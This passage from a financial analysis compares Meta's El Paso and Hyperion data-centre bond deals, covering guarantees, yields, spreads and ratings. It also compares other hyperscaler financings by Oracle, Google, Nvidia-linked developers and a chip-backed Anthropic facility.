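Meta kept the ownership split, the lease terms and the length of the guarantee. Most of the advisers also stayed the same. Latham & Watkins, Eversheds Sutherland, Arthur D. Little, Marsh and Arup worked for Meta on both deals, and Kirkland & Ellis represented the partner's funds both times.

The guarantee seems to follow the same formula in both deals, with a starting threshold about 3% to 4% above the amount of the bonds. As a share of development costs, though, the threshold is 104% at Hyperion and only 93% at El Paso. This suggests that Meta and its partners set the threshold to cover the debt, and that the cost of the buildings mattered only indirectly.

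According to MTS, JPMorgan strategist Michael Cembalest said that Hyperion's threshold stays above the outstanding debt whenever the two sides measure it. If El Paso works the same way, its threshold would be at least $11.3 billion at the end of year four, slightly more than the $11 billion in the earlier examples. Cembalest also reportedly said that Meta had promised Blue Owl's funds a minimum return. Meta mentions no such promise in either of its announcements. If it exists, Blue Owl's equity is closer to a loan, and it would be important to know whether BlackRock got the same terms.

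It was unclear whether Meta would repeat the Hyperion structure. Sean McDevitt of Arthur D. Little told Goldman that the deal was "replicable", though the firm had advised Meta on it. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column from late February, argued that the deal might not be a template, because it depended on Meta's auditor accepting a close judgment. Early reports in May that El Paso would be financed mostly with debt were also consistent with a simpler deal, in which Meta borrowed more and kept more of the campus.

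By July Meta had chosen the Hyperion structure for El Paso. This partly answers IFR's objection, since Meta was evidently satisfied enough with the structure to use it again, but it doesn't show that another company's auditor would accept it.

### What changed besides the price?

El Paso's debt equals 90% of its development costs, compared with 101% at Hyperion, mostly because El Paso has a shorter construction schedule. Its bondholders should wait about 2.3 years for the leases to begin, while Hyperion's had to wait about 3.6. Interest over those periods comes to $2.2 billion at El Paso, or about 16% of development costs, and $6.5 billion at Hyperion, or 24%. That difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between the debt ratios, so the gap is not strong evidence that lenders had become more careful.

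El Paso's bonds also have more ratings than Beignet's. Only S&P had rated Beignet's, which was unusual for such a large sale. According to 赵, S&P, Fitch and KBRA all rated El Paso's. Extra ratings make a bond easier to sell to investors whose rules require at least two.

Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan sold El Paso's bonds to the wider market, with no reported anchor investor like PIMCO. For Hyperion, MTS quotes a Morgan Stanley banker who said that "a low double-digit number of investors" bought the bonds, so the average purchase was more than $1 billion.

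赵 also reports that Meta has to pay any construction costs above 105% of the original budget, which makes El Paso safer for BlackRock's funds than their 80% stake suggests. If that budget is $14 billion, the owners share only the first $700 million of an overrun. In the earlier example of a $16 billion campus, BlackRock's side would owe $560 million of the $2 billion overrun instead of $1.6 billion, and Meta would pay the other $1.44 billion. Gosselin describes the deals as near-copies, so Hyperion probably has a similar limit.

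### Why did the yield rise by almost a point?

El Paso's bonds yield 0.95 percentage points more than Hyperion's did when they were issued. On $12.55 billion of bonds, that adds about $120 million in interest in the first full year. El Paso's published spread over Treasuries is 0.63 points wider than Hyperion's, which leaves about 0.3 points for the rise in Treasury yields.

This probably exaggerates the change in the spread, because the banks seem to have measured the two spreads against different Treasuries. Hyperion's yield minus its spread is 4.33%, but the 10-year Treasury yielded only about 4% that day. Morgan Stanley may have used a yield for about 16 years, roughly the average time until Beignet repays each dollar of principal. For El Paso, the banks used the 10-year Treasury, which yielded about 4.66%. Longer Treasuries yielded more than the 10-year in both months, so a bond's spread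 looks narrower when measured against a 16-year yield.

| How the spreads are measured | Rise from Treasury yields | Rise from the spread |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.33 points | 0.63 points |
| Both against the 10-year Treasury | About 0.66 points | About 0.29 points |

The second row is the fairer comparison. It is also consistent with the *Financial Times*, which was told by people familiar with the sale that some investors wanted a risk premium about 0.4 percentage points higher than Hyperion's. In that comparison, the wider spread accounts for a third or slightly more of the increase, and higher Treasury yields for the rest.

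The glut of technology debt is again the most likely reason for the wider spread, and Hindustan Times' *The Price to Finance the AI Data Center Boom Is Rising* (2026) also links El Paso's higher rate to it. According to Bank of America figures cited by 李, AI-related companies had taken on $270 billion in new debt by early July 2026, nearly twice the total for all of 2025.

Investors had also become less eager to buy Meta's ordinary bonds. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) reported that orders for Meta's April sale peaked at $96 billion, down from about $125 billion in October. Still, those orders were 3.8 times the amount for sale, compared with 1.6 times at El Paso. Investors were much more reluctant to buy Meta's debt through a holding company.

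### How have the Hyperion bonds done?

Investors' opinions moved more between the two sales than a comparison of the sales suggests, because Beignet sold Hyperion's bonds very cheaply. InforCapital reports that their price rose from 100 cents on the dollar to more than 110 within days. By late July 2026 it had fallen to about 96, according to 赵. The yields and spreads below are estimated from those prices, assuming mortgage-like repayments from 2029. Spreads are measured against Treasuries of similar average length.

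| Date | Price | Yield | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale, 16 October 2025 | 100 | 6.6% | 2.25 points |
| Days later | 110 | About 5.6% | About 1.3 points |
| 23 July 2026 | 96 | About 7.0% | About 2.2 points |

The early jump suggests that Meta could have borrowed for about a percentage point less, which would have saved around $270 million a year. IFR likewise complained that Meta had "paid above its curve". Two weeks later Meta sold 20-year bonds in its own name at a spread of only 0.88 points, according to The DESK's *Origination*. But the price of 110 may overstate what Beignet could have got for the whole issue, because PIMCO held most of the bonds and other investors were competing for a fairly small supply.

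The first days of trading suggest that the terms of the Hyperion sale were generous to the lenders. This is almost the opposite of what Capacity means when it contrasts El Paso with Hyperion's "generous terms". El Paso's bonds rose only a little over 2% in early trading, so their sellers got much closer to the best available price than Hyperion's did, though in a worse market.

By July the spread on Hyperion's bonds was back to about where it had started. Their price was below 100 mainly because Treasury yields had risen. Investors who bought at the original sale would have earned about 5% in interest by then and lost 4% on the price, for a small overall gain. Anyone who bought at 110 would have lost about 8% after interest.

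The spread widened by about 0.9 points between the early peak and July. The average spread on Meta's own debt widened by about 0.45 points over the year to July, so perhaps half of the widening reflects investors' lower opinion of Meta's debt in general. The other half is specific to the holding company's bonds. Some of that may reflect doubt about the structure, but by July investors also knew that more bonds of this kind were coming, and the scarcity that had helped push Beignet's price to 110 was gone.

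### Is the Hyperion structure working?

Hyperion is still under construction, and there are no reports that Beignet has missed a payment. On the day of the El Paso announcement, Crowe (2026) reported in *Northeast Louisiana seeing early benefits from Meta construction* that the campus was already helping the local economy but had not opened.

In its accounts, Meta valued its 20% stake at $2.37 billion at the end of March 2026, up from $1.83 billion three months earlier. If that value reflects what Meta has contributed, and Blue Owl's side has paid its proportional share, the owners had put in about $11.9 billion by then, or 44% of the budget. The builders may not have spent all of it yet.

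Meta has since expanded its plans for the site to 5 gigawatts, at a cost of more than $50 billion. The expansion could make the first buildings more useful to Meta, which would then be more likely to renew their leases. It could also make the buildings harder to sell, because they would compete with any other space on the site that Meta no longer wanted.

The bonds' price reflects what investors think of the structure, but its most unusual parts are still untested. Meta's rent at Hyperion starts in 2029, and Meta can first leave in mid-2033. The guarantee won't be tested until Meta leaves or ends a lease early. If El Paso's leases begin in late 2028, Meta can first leave there about six months sooner than at Hyperion, so El Paso's version of the structure may be tested first.

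## How have other hyperscalers paid for data centers?

If Meta no longer needs the El Paso data center in 2032, its guarantee will require it to cover much of the loss. Other companies' data center financing deals from 2025 and 2026 divide this kind of loss differently, depending on who borrowed the money and who promised to keep paying.

### Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft

A company can build data centers with cash from its business and sell ordinary bonds to cover the rest. If a campus proves useless, the company still has to repay its bondholders in full, so its shareholders bear the loss. Bond investors don't need to know much about any one building, because the whole company is liable for the debt.

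This suits companies with very high credit ratings. Microsoft is rated AAA, Alphabet AA+ and Amazon AA, according to Quirke's *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (2026). In July, Alphabet forecast capex of $195–205 billion for 2026, enough to pay for about 14 El Paso campuses, though capex includes servers and El Paso's budget doesn't. Amazon forecast about $200 billion in February. Quirke writes that these companies can no longer pay for everything from the cash they generate, and that Amazon's free cash flow is barely positive.

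Bonds sold in the autumn of 2025 show how cheaply the strongest companies could borrow:

| Borrower | S&P rating at the time | Bond | Spread over Treasuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | AA+ | 50-year, November 2025 | 1.07 points |
| Amazon | AA | 40-year, November 2025 | 0.85 points |
| Meta | AA- | 40-year, October 2025 | 1.10 points |
| Oracle | BBB | 40-year, September 2025 | 1.37 points |

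Oracle's rating was five notches below Meta's, but it paid only 0.27 percentage points more to borrow. Investors have since become much more selective. In October 2026, insuring Meta's debt against default cost a record 1.193% a year. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) puts the price for Oracle at about 3% in mid-November.

Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also rent data centers from developers, and a long lease is similar to debt. So even a company with a AAA rating relies on developers' borrowing to finance some of the buildings it uses.

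### Oracle borrowed far more than it earned

Oracle, best known for database software, has become one of the largest builders of AI data centers, and its biggest AI customer is OpenAI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in the fiscal year ending 31 May 2026, Oracle's capital spending rose 162% to $55.66 billion and its free cash flow was negative $23.7 billion. Cash from Oracle's operations therefore covered about $32 billion of the spending.

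Oracle reported raising $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity that year. All the debt came from two bond sales. The first, for $18 billion, drew orders of nearly $88 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025). The second, for $25 billion, came in February 2026, after weeks in which Oracle's debt had traded like junk bonds. Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026) attributes the recovery in demand to Oracle's announcement the day before that it would also raise about $25 billion of equity.

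That reassured bond investors for a few months. On 9 July, S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, with a stable outlook, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026). Quirke explains that S&P had underestimated how much Oracle would need to invest. S&P now expected Oracle to run a cash deficit of about $42 billion in fiscal 2027, nearly double its earlier forecast.

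S&P also worried about Oracle's reliance on OpenAI. It estimated that OpenAI accounted for around half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue. If OpenAI needed less computing or couldn't pay, Oracle would still owe its bondholders, landlords and suppliers.

One more cut by S&P would make Oracle's rating junk, and Oracle would be an unusually large company to lose its investment-grade rating. It had $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's main index of US corporate debt, more than any non-financial company except Amazon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). A junk rating would force some owners of those bonds to sell them.

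The other big agencies have been more lenient. On 2 November, Moody's affirmed Oracle at Baa2, its equivalent of BBB, but kept a negative outlook. 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) lists Moody's reasons, including free cash flow of negative $35 billion over the year to August and debt of more than four times annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Fitch affirmed Oracle at BBB with a stable outlook the same day and considered its financial flexibility adequate, with over $37 billion of cash and securities, according to 东方财富网's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026).

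Dubitsky thinks all three agencies are far too generous and puts Oracle's debt at 9.3 times earnings. Moody's says only that the multiple is above four. Dubitsky emphasizes that Oracle has $300 billion of leases and equipment contracts on top of its debt. As with Meta, how indebted Oracle looks depends heavily on what the analyst counts.

### What does Oracle pay now?

In June, Oracle's management said it didn't expect to raise more debt in calendar 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Oracle Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). On 2 November it sold $10 billion of notes anyway, along with $10 billion of shares. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) gives the terms:

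| Due | Amount | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2 billion | 7.00% |
| 2031 | $1.75 billion | 7.45% |
| 2033 | $2.25 billion | 7.85% |
| 2037 | $2.5 billion | 8.00% |
| 2046 | $1.5 billion | 8.65% |

Interest on these notes comes to about $777 million a year. El Paso's bonds pay 7.534%, less than Oracle's seven-year notes, even though the last payment on the El Paso bonds isn't due until 2048. The sales were three months apart, so changes in the market may explain some of the gap. But it's fairly clear that investors would rather depend on Meta's rent and guarantee, through a company with no other business, than lend directly to Oracle.

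Five days before the November sale, Oracle promised to limit new financing for AI to $20 billion through fiscal 2030, not counting refinanced debt. The sale seems to have used the whole allowance. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026) reported that Oracle also expected its capital spending to peak this fiscal year and next, so its greatest need for cash is still ahead.

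Oracle said on 20 November that it had all the funding it needed for its OpenAI contract, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). It is relying on vendor financing, in which suppliers let it pay later, and on customers who pay in advance or provide their own hardware. It projects positive free cash flow from the second half of fiscal 2028 and at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. If those forecasts are too optimistic, Oracle will have to go back on its claim to have enough funding, slow construction, or get more money from suppliers and customers.

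Meta builds most of its data center capacity itself, and some of the largest debts behind Oracle's data centers are on other companies' books. *Capacity* therefore oversimplifies when it says that Meta puts most of its AI spending into special-purpose vehicles while Oracle keeps its borrowing visible on its own books.

### The Michigan campus is El Paso's closest match

The developer Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone are building a data center campus in Washtenaw County, Michigan, and renting all of it to Oracle. The campus has a planned capacity of 974 megawatts, almost the same as El Paso's. KBRA (2026) gave a BBB rating to the $14 billion of notes that pay for its construction.

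| | El Paso | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 1 gigawatt | 974 megawatts |
| Debt | $12.55 billion | $14 billion |
| Borrower | Holding company with 80% of the venture | Company that owns the campus |
| Tenant | Meta | An Oracle subsidiary |
| Firm lease | 4 years | Long enough to repay the notes without a renewal |
| Guarantee | Meta covers part of any fall in value for 16 years | Oracle Corporation guarantees the rent |
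| Who manages construction | Meta | A contractor, Walbridge Aldinger |
| KBRA rating | AA-, provisional | BBB |
| Yield | 7.534% | Not in KBRA's announcement |

KBRA doesn't state the length of Oracle's leases either, but it considers it a strength of the notes that repayment doesn't depend on Oracle renewing them. Clifford Chance, which worked on the deal, groups it with deals whose leases run until the bonds mature.

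The Michigan lenders have the stronger lease. Oracle can't simply leave after four years, and it has only limited rights to end the leases. Rent begins on fixed dates even if the buildings are late, and Oracle can't end the leases because of the delay. After construction, it has to maintain everything, including the buildings' structure.

The lenders also have a more direct claim on the property than El Paso's bondholders do, since the borrower owns the campus.

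Even so, KBRA rated Michigan's notes five notches lower than El Paso's bonds. Most of that difference must come from the tenant, Oracle, because KBRA says it could lower the rating if Oracle's credit quality worsens, or raise it after construction if Oracle's credit quality improves. S&P downgraded Oracle ten weeks after KBRA published its rating.

Construction risk is another reason for a lower rating. At El Paso, Meta pays any costs beyond 105% of the budget. In Michigan, the lenders rely on a limited guarantee from Related's parent company and a contingency of about 12.4% of the budget, which would be about $1.7 billion on a $14 billion budget. KBRA expects contractors to finish the buildings between December 2026 and January 2028, and describes the construction risk as elevated but well mitigated.

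The average debt service coverage ratio is 1.14, so for every $1 the borrower owes in a year, it should have $1.14 available. That would be a small margin for most businesses, which have unpredictable costs, but here Oracle pays the operating costs and the rent hardly changes. The rough estimates for El Paso imply a smaller ratio of about 1.04, though a slightly different rent would change it considerably.

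The two deals' borrowing costs are hard to compare without a published yield. Lenders ordinarily require a higher yield from a BBB borrower than from one rated AA-, so the Michigan notes should have yielded more if both deals had been sold on the same day. But KBRA rated the Michigan notes on 1 May, almost three months before El Paso's sale, and demand for technology bonds weakened in between.

Dubitsky cites reports that an $18 billion loan for another Oracle-linked project, the Jupiter campus in New Mexico, was trading at about 90 cents on the dollar in November. At that price, the lenders had a paper loss of about $1.8 billion. Oracle doesn't owe them the difference, but when existing loans trade at a discount, developers have a harder time getting new ones on good terms.

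### What would it cost Oracle to leave?

Oracle's promise in Michigan could cost about the same as Meta's in El Paso, though it looks much larger. If Oracle's lease lasts 15 years, a common term, and the developer repays its notes over the same period in equal annual payments at 7.5% interest, the developer would owe about $1.59 billion a year. With coverage of 1.14, meaning that rent is 1.14 times the debt payments, Oracle would pay about $1.8 billion a year in rent.

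If Oracle no longer needed the campus after four years, it would still owe 11 years of rent, worth about $13.2 billion at that point. KBRA says Oracle can sublet the space, so its loss would depend on what other tenants would pay. The table compares this case with Meta leaving El Paso when its guarantee threshold is $11 billion, assuming that campus's value falls in line with market rents. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

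| What other tenants would pay | Oracle's loss on the remaining lease | Meta's guarantee payment |
|---|---|---|
| The full rent | 0 | 0 |
| Half the rent | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Nothing | 13.2 | 11 |

Oracle would pay over 11 years and have to find the subtenants itself, whereas Meta would pay a lump sum and BlackRock's side would then have to deal with the buildings.

When the leases start, Oracle would have to record all 15 years of rent, a liability of about $16 billion on these assumptions. Meta could record about $5.6 billion for a campus of the same size if it counted only the first four years of rent. An investor comparing the two balance sheets might conclude that Oracle had committed to almost three times as much, even though leaving after four years would cost the two companies a similar amount.

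### Short debt on a long lease

A Nevada project has nearly the opposite structure to El Paso's. The developer Fleet Data Centers sold $4.6 billion of 6.5% notes to build a 230-megawatt data center near Reno (Fleet Data Centers, 2026). The tenant has signed a triple-net lease for 197 months (more than 16 years), but the notes fall due in 2031.

Fleet describes the tenant only as a company rated AA- with a market value above $3 trillion. The tenant is probably Nvidia, the chip designer, because Meta has the same rating but is worth much less.

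Fleet's tenant has to pay rent into the 2040s, even if it stops needing the space in 2030. Lenders worry mainly about 2031, when Fleet's notes come due. Five years of rent won't repay much of the debt, so Fleet will probably have to borrow again, with more than ten years of the lease remaining. It should be able to do so if investors still want data center debt and interest rates are tolerable. At El Paso the financing is in place until 2048, but the rent is firm only until about 2032. After that, BlackRock's lenders depend on the market for data centers.

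### Google guarantees other companies' rent

Google has used its credit to help smaller companies rent data centers. In August 2025, TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner converting its sites to AI data centers, announced long leases with Fluidstack, a young cloud company. Few lenders would have financed a large building on Fluidstack's credit alone, so Google agreed to guarantee up to about $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations. Cipher Mining announced a similar deal in September, with Google guaranteeing $1.4 billion. In December, Hut 8, another bitcoin miner, said Google would back Fluidstack's 15-year lease at its River Bend campus in Louisiana.

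If one of these campuses turns out to be unneeded, Fluidstack still owes the rent. Google has to pay only if Fluidstack doesn't, and only up to any limit in the guarantee. The landlord and its lenders could lose money if the guarantee doesn't cover all the unpaid rent.

In return, TeraWulf and Cipher gave Google warrants, which are rights to buy their shares at a set price, so Google can profit if the landlords do well. At El Paso, Meta instead keeps a stake in the campus itself.

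S&P and Fitch rated River Bend's bonds BBB-, eight notches below Alphabet's AA+, even though Google guaranteed the rent. A rent guarantee is less useful if the building is never finished, and it doesn't cover the campus's value. At El Paso, Meta guarantees much of the campus's value and takes on most of the construction risk, and S&P rated those bonds only one notch below Meta.

Clifford Chance compares River Bend with Beacon Point, a Texas campus by the same developer where a hyperscaler rents the space directly. Moody's rated Beacon Point's bonds Baa2, one notch above River Bend's, and investors accepted a yield about 0.2 percentage points lower. The two bond sales were only about six weeks apart.

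This is only suggestive evidence that investors prefer a hyperscaler as a tenant rather than as a guarantor. Clifford Chance cautions that the deals also differed in timing and in their protections against construction problems. The higher rating is even weaker evidence, since different agencies rated the two deals. A difference of 0.2 percentage points comes to $2 million a year on $1 billion of bonds, so a guarantee seems to work almost as well as a direct lease when the other terms are similar.

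### Borrowing against the chips

The financings described so far mainly pay for buildings, but Capacity reports one that pays for computing used by Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models. A special-purpose vehicle borrows $35 billion from Apollo and Blackstone, two large investment firms, and the chips secure the debt. Anthropic is not a hyperscaler, but the financing is nearly three times the size of El Paso's bond sale.

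In a typical deal of this kind, the vehicle buys the chips, rents them to the AI company and uses the rent to repay its lenders. If the AI company stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and sell them or rent them to someone else. How much they recover depends on how fast the chips have lost value.

For example, suppose lenders provide $8 billion for chips that cost $10 billion, and the vehicle repays a quarter of the loan each year. After two years it still owes $4 billion. The lenders are safe if the used chips are worth $5 billion, but they lose $1 billion if a better generation of chips has cut that value to $3 billion.

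A chip-backed loan like this has to be short because the chips won't last. Capacity's complaint about using long-term debt to pay for short-lived chips therefore applies less to such loans than one might expect, as long as the borrower repays them quickly. Capacity's concern about the Anthropic facility is that so much AI financing depends on the same few suppliers and customers.

Oracle also avoids paying for chips by having some of its largest customers prepay for them or supply their own. In June, it valued the hardware in these contracts at $75 billion. If chips supplied by a customer became obsolete, the customer would own the outdated hardware and Oracle would still have the building.

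### Where does El Paso fit?

Clifford Chance sorts data center bonds into three groups. In the first, a financially strong hyperscaler rents the campus directly and guarantees the debt, so the bond's rating follows the tenant's. In the second, the lease is strong enough for an investment-grade rating, but rating agencies lower the bond's rating because of risks such as unfinished construction or a large final repayment. In the third, the bonds are junk because the hyperscaler provides little or no support, or provides it only once rent payments begin.

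Clifford Chance puts Michigan and Meta's Hyperion campus in the first group. El Paso belongs there too because its terms closely resemble Hyperion's. River Bend and Beacon Point belong to the second group, and the bonds that Galaxy Digital sold at 10% for CoreWeave's data center appear to fit the third.

The fit is slightly odd, though. Clifford Chance says the first group's leases run until the bonds mature. Michigan seems to fit that description, but Hyperion and El Paso do only if Meta uses every option to extend. The firm also says in the briefing that a tenant's right to leave whenever it likes is a "non-starter" for the rating agencies, yet Meta can leave El Paso every four years for any reason.

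The guarantee resolves most of this contradiction. Clifford Chance recommends that any right to end a lease early come with a fee large enough to cover the outstanding debt. El Paso's guarantee resembles such a fee, minus whatever the campus is still worth. Bondholders have less certainty than they would with a 20-year lease, because someone has to value or sell the campus first, but the guarantee is meant to cover the same debt.

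Clifford Chance also notes that rating agencies treat the same lease term differently, so choosing an agency is part of designing a deal. Moody's, which has warned about short leases with residual value guarantees, is not among the agencies reported to have rated El Paso's bonds. Meta and BlackRock may have left it out for other reasons, such as cost or Moody's methods for rating project debt.

Meta's 20% stake is also unusual because it gives Meta a share of the gain or loss on a single campus. Oracle has no reported stake in the Michigan campus, and Google's warrants are for shares in its landlords' whole businesses.

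The structure would be much less useful to Oracle, because S&P would presumably rate the bonds one notch below Oracle's own rating, at BB+, which is junk. When Oracle needed $20 billion in November, it sold shares and bonds in its own name. Microsoft's guarantee would be worth even more than Meta's, but Microsoft can borrow so cheaply that it would have less reason to pay investors extra for an unusual structure.

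The table leaves out the Anthropic facility because it pays for chips. The yields come from different dates and maturities, so small differences between them don't mean much.

| Financing | Owner of the property | Borrower | Guarantor | Rating | Yield or interest rate | In the accounts of the company behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon bond, November 2025 | Amazon | Amazon | None | AA | 0.85 points over Treasuries | All of it is Amazon's debt |
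| Oracle notes, November 2026 | Oracle and its landlords | Oracle | None | BBB- (S&P's rating of Oracle), Baa2, BBB | 7.00–8.65% | All of it is Oracle's debt |
| Michigan | Related Digital and Blackstone's vehicle | The same vehicle | Oracle, for the rent | BBB | Not in KBRA's announcement | Oracle records the rent for the full firm term once the leases start |
| Nevada | Fleet's vehicle | The same vehicle | None named | Not in Fleet's announcement | 6.50% | The tenant records 197 months of rent once the lease starts |
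| River Bend | Hut 8 | Hut 8's vehicle | Google, for Fluidstack's rent | BBB- | About 0.2 points above Beacon Point | Google has a guarantee, and most of the possible cost is off its balance sheet |
| Hyperion | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | Beignet Investor | Meta, for part of the value | A+ | 6.58% | Meta records its stake, and the rent it expects to pay once the leases start |
| El Paso | BlackRock funds 80%, Meta 20% | Sopaipilla Investor | Meta, for part of the value | A+, AA-, AA-, all provisional | 7.53% | The same as Hyperion, if Meta treats the two alike |
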